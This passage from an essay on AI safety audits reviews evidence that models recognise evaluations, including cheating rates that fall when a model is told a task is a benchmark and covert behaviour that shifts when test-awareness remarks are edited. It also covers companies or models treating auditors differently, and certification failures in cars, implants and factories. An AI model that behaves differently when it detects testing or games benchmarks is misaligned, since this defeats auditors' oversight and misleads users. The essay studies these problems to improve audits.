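Most leading models can now tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read records of tests and of real use and judged which was which. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored highest among their own company's models. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from six kinds of standard test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.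 It relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

It is less clear how often models think about this without being asked. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found remarks about being tested in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast.

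A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so fewer remarks about being tested don't prove that models are less aware of it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko about a similar change. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

Awareness matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed:

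- In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described editing a model's written reasoning. When the researchers deleted its remarks about being tested, it behaved covertly more often. When they inserted such remarks, it did so less often.
- Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.
- In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work in a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.
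- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests.

The last result is reassuring in one way, because it means a safety test can make a model look worse than it is. It also suggests that being tested may matter less than what the model thinks the test is for. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, their performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the test's correct purpose shifted their performance substantially in one direction, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted it substantially in the other. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. An auditor can't correct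 for this by subtracting the same number of points from every test score, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model's guess.

Developers could help by reporting how much a model's awareness of being tested changes their results. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which readers of the audit most need to know.

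Replaying real conversations seems the most promising remedy. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Li and colleagues report that models' safety-related behaviour also changed when researchers altered the internal signals connected with test awareness, but an auditor needs white-box access to try this. A simpler idea is to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Krywko reports that Chiodo wants auditors to do this, while Steinhardt objects that random samples of use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Steinhardt's objection is strongest for an unreleased model, which has no real users to sample. For a chatbot with millions of users, a random sample could at least show how often it is failing now.

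### Showing the auditor a better system

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide to cheat on emissions tests. The software recognised a laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratories' measurements were accurate, but they didn't show how the cars behaved in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the higher road emissions in 2014 by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

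An AI company could easily do something similar, because it usually knows which accounts belong to the auditor. It could send their requests to a more cautious model or apply a stricter filter. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no outputs may have no way to notice, as in the swapped-answer experiment described earlier. The tested and public versions differed in a less serious case in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking. That version came second, but the one Meta released for download was later ranked much lower.

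AI models can also treat auditors differently without any instruction from the company. Coding assistants often give the model the user's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that when frontier models inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher, or someone from certain AI organisations, they could become less confident about their own behaviour, less suspicious of harmful requests and more inclined to reason before answering. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but well-known AI researchers are the kind of people likely to carry out an audit.

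Car regulators responded by testing cars on the road, and the EU has required this for new models since 2017. Similarly, an AI auditor can open ordinary accounts under ordinary names, pay the normal price, and compare the answers with those from the official test account. Uninvited auditors already do much the same, because they have no official account. A company's terms of use may forbid this, so the audit contract should explicitly allow it. This method doesn't work for models that a company uses only internally. For those, the auditor needs records linking the tested version to the one in use, and a way to check that the records are genuine.

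### From "complied" to "safe"

Suppose an auditor concludes that a developer "substantially complied with its published framework during 2027, based on the records reviewed". The developer's press release announces that "an independent audit has confirmed our safety practices". A hospital choosing a chatbot then enters "independently audited: yes" on a purchasing form. Nobody has lied, but the hospital now believes the chatbot is safe, which the auditor never examined. The framework may set a lenient limit, as in the Illinois threshold example, and the company may have followed it perfectly.

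A narrow scope misleads readers in the same way. Someone who remembers only that outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in may assume they checked OpenAI's safeguards, but the terms of their investigation excluded those safeguards.

In a January 2021 press release, HireVue selectively quoted its auditors' finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It announced at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis, the most criticised part of its video interviews. The quotation was accurate, but readers could easily have concluded that the auditors had cleared all of HireVue's products, when they had reviewed only the documentation for one assessment. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit report, objected that the audit hadn't examined the facial analysis.

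Redaction gives a company another opportunity to do this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said the company couldn't remove an embedded evaluator's finding just because it was unfavourable, but would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her concern is reasonable, because many unfavourable findings are also security-sensitive. If one phrase defeats a chatbot's filter, publishing it would help attackers. The company could remove the phrase and keep the finding that the filter is easy to defeat, but it will be tempted to remove both.

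In the United States, a company that includes a financial auditor's opinion in the documents for a public share sale must file the auditor's written consent. A similar term in AI audit contracts would let the auditor approve any public statement about the result, or at least correct a misleading one. It wouldn't stop the hospital from reducing a careful sentence to "yes" on a form, so the form should also include a field for what the audit covered.

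### A certified implant maker and a certified factory

In other industries, products and workplaces with valid certificates have seriously harmed people. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which approved PIP's quality system under EU rules. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and staff hid the evidence before inspections. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel, and it never had the implants tested. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

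In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might not meet the rules. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility, until the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in 2021. By then, PIP's founder had gone to prison for fraud, but many of the women were still waiting for compensation.

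On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, after a Pakistani subcontractor inspected it. Many workers couldn't escape the fire because exits were locked and windows were barred. An inquiry by Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency criticised the factory's lack of usable emergency exits.

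The courts mostly dealt with other questions. In 2019, a German court dismissed a claim by a survivor and relatives against KiK, the factory's main customer, because they had brought it too late under Pakistani law. In 2020, a court in Karachi found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. The arson finding does not explain why so many people were trapped in a building that had just passed an inspection.

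The PIP certificate covered a quality system, so the contents of an implant could go unchecked. SA8000 did cover fire safety, but the failure in Karachi lay in how inspectors checked the building, so a wider scope wouldn't have saved the workers. An AI audit can fail in either way. An auditor might approve a developer's procedure for testing models without testing a model, or might be asked to examine a safeguard and accept a manager's word that it works. The implant maker and the Karachi factory were also their certifiers' customers, which gave the certifiers the usual temptation to be lenient.

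Both disasters led to changes that AI regulators could copy. EU rules now require certifiers of many medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product where appropriate. In the clothing industry, the larger change came after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, when clothing brands signed a legally binding agreement, the Accord, under which independent engineers inspect factories and publish their findings. The Accord expanded to Pakistan in 2023. An AI auditor could similarly choose a model version or a week of records to test without warning. Nobody yet requires this of frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for their highest assurance level.

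### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offered a more general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Outsiders often can't judge specialised work directly, so they audit the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce the policies, signatures and records that auditors look for. These may have little effect on the real work or take time away from it. The audit still reassures people, even if nobody can say how much it has improved safety. Power called such exercises "rituals of verification". When one fails, people usually demand more auditing and rarely question the practice itself.

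Much of this could happen in AI. A developer might have to publish a safety framework, an auditor would check that employees followed it, and the developer would hire more people to document their compliance. If a model then caused a disaster, legislators might ask for longer frameworks and more frequent audits. Chiodo argued to Krywko that auditors need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

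Power's argument is less convincing for audits that measure results directly. In the Gujarat trial, better audits led factories to release less pollution, and Gender Shades was followed by lower error rates for darker-skinned women. In both cases, the auditors or the people who checked their work could measure the pollution or error rates. Power's criticism applies best where there is no agreed way to measure safety, as with much of what frontier developers do.

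Critics use the term "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for audits that make a company look more responsible than it is. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used it in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. Like Costanza-Chock and colleagues, they were concerned about poorly defined audits. A company can engage in audit washing without intending to deceive anyone, if it believes that a narrow audit has shown its product to be safe.

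Manheim and colleagues worry about "safety washing" and think that writing more audit standards could do harm, because the standards would soon become numerous and inconsistent, and developers' systems would outgrow them. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards and also examines how a company works, including whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns. Nuclear and aviation regulators already look at safety culture. A board could update a checklist faster than a legislature could, but its audits could still become a formality unless it regularly compared their results with later accidents and dropped the checks that didn't help predict them.

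### Liability and other evidence

A certifier that might have to pay for a careless report has a reason to check more carefully. The PIP case shows that courts can hold a certifier responsible, but doing so took more than a decade after the fraud came to light. The threat of liability may also push auditors towards narrow questions. And if a frontier model caused a catastrophe, the damages could easily exceed everything an audit firm owned, so the firm would need insurance for the threat to have much effect. No court appears to have made an AI auditor pay for a mistaken favourable report yet.

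Comparing audits with evidence from other sources would also help. Surgeons' reports helped expose PIP, and university researchers with portable equipment caught Volkswagen. For the medical chatbot, this could mean combining the auditor's 3,000 tests with a red team's attacks, patients' complaints, and a sample of recent conversations. A developer could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and outsiders could challenge each step.

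However, several pieces of evidence may share a weakness. If the auditor's conversation sample, the company's incident count and its monitoring figures all come from the same logs, a fault in the logs could make all three look reassuring. A complaint that a patient sends straight to a regulator is useful partly because it doesn't depend on those logs.
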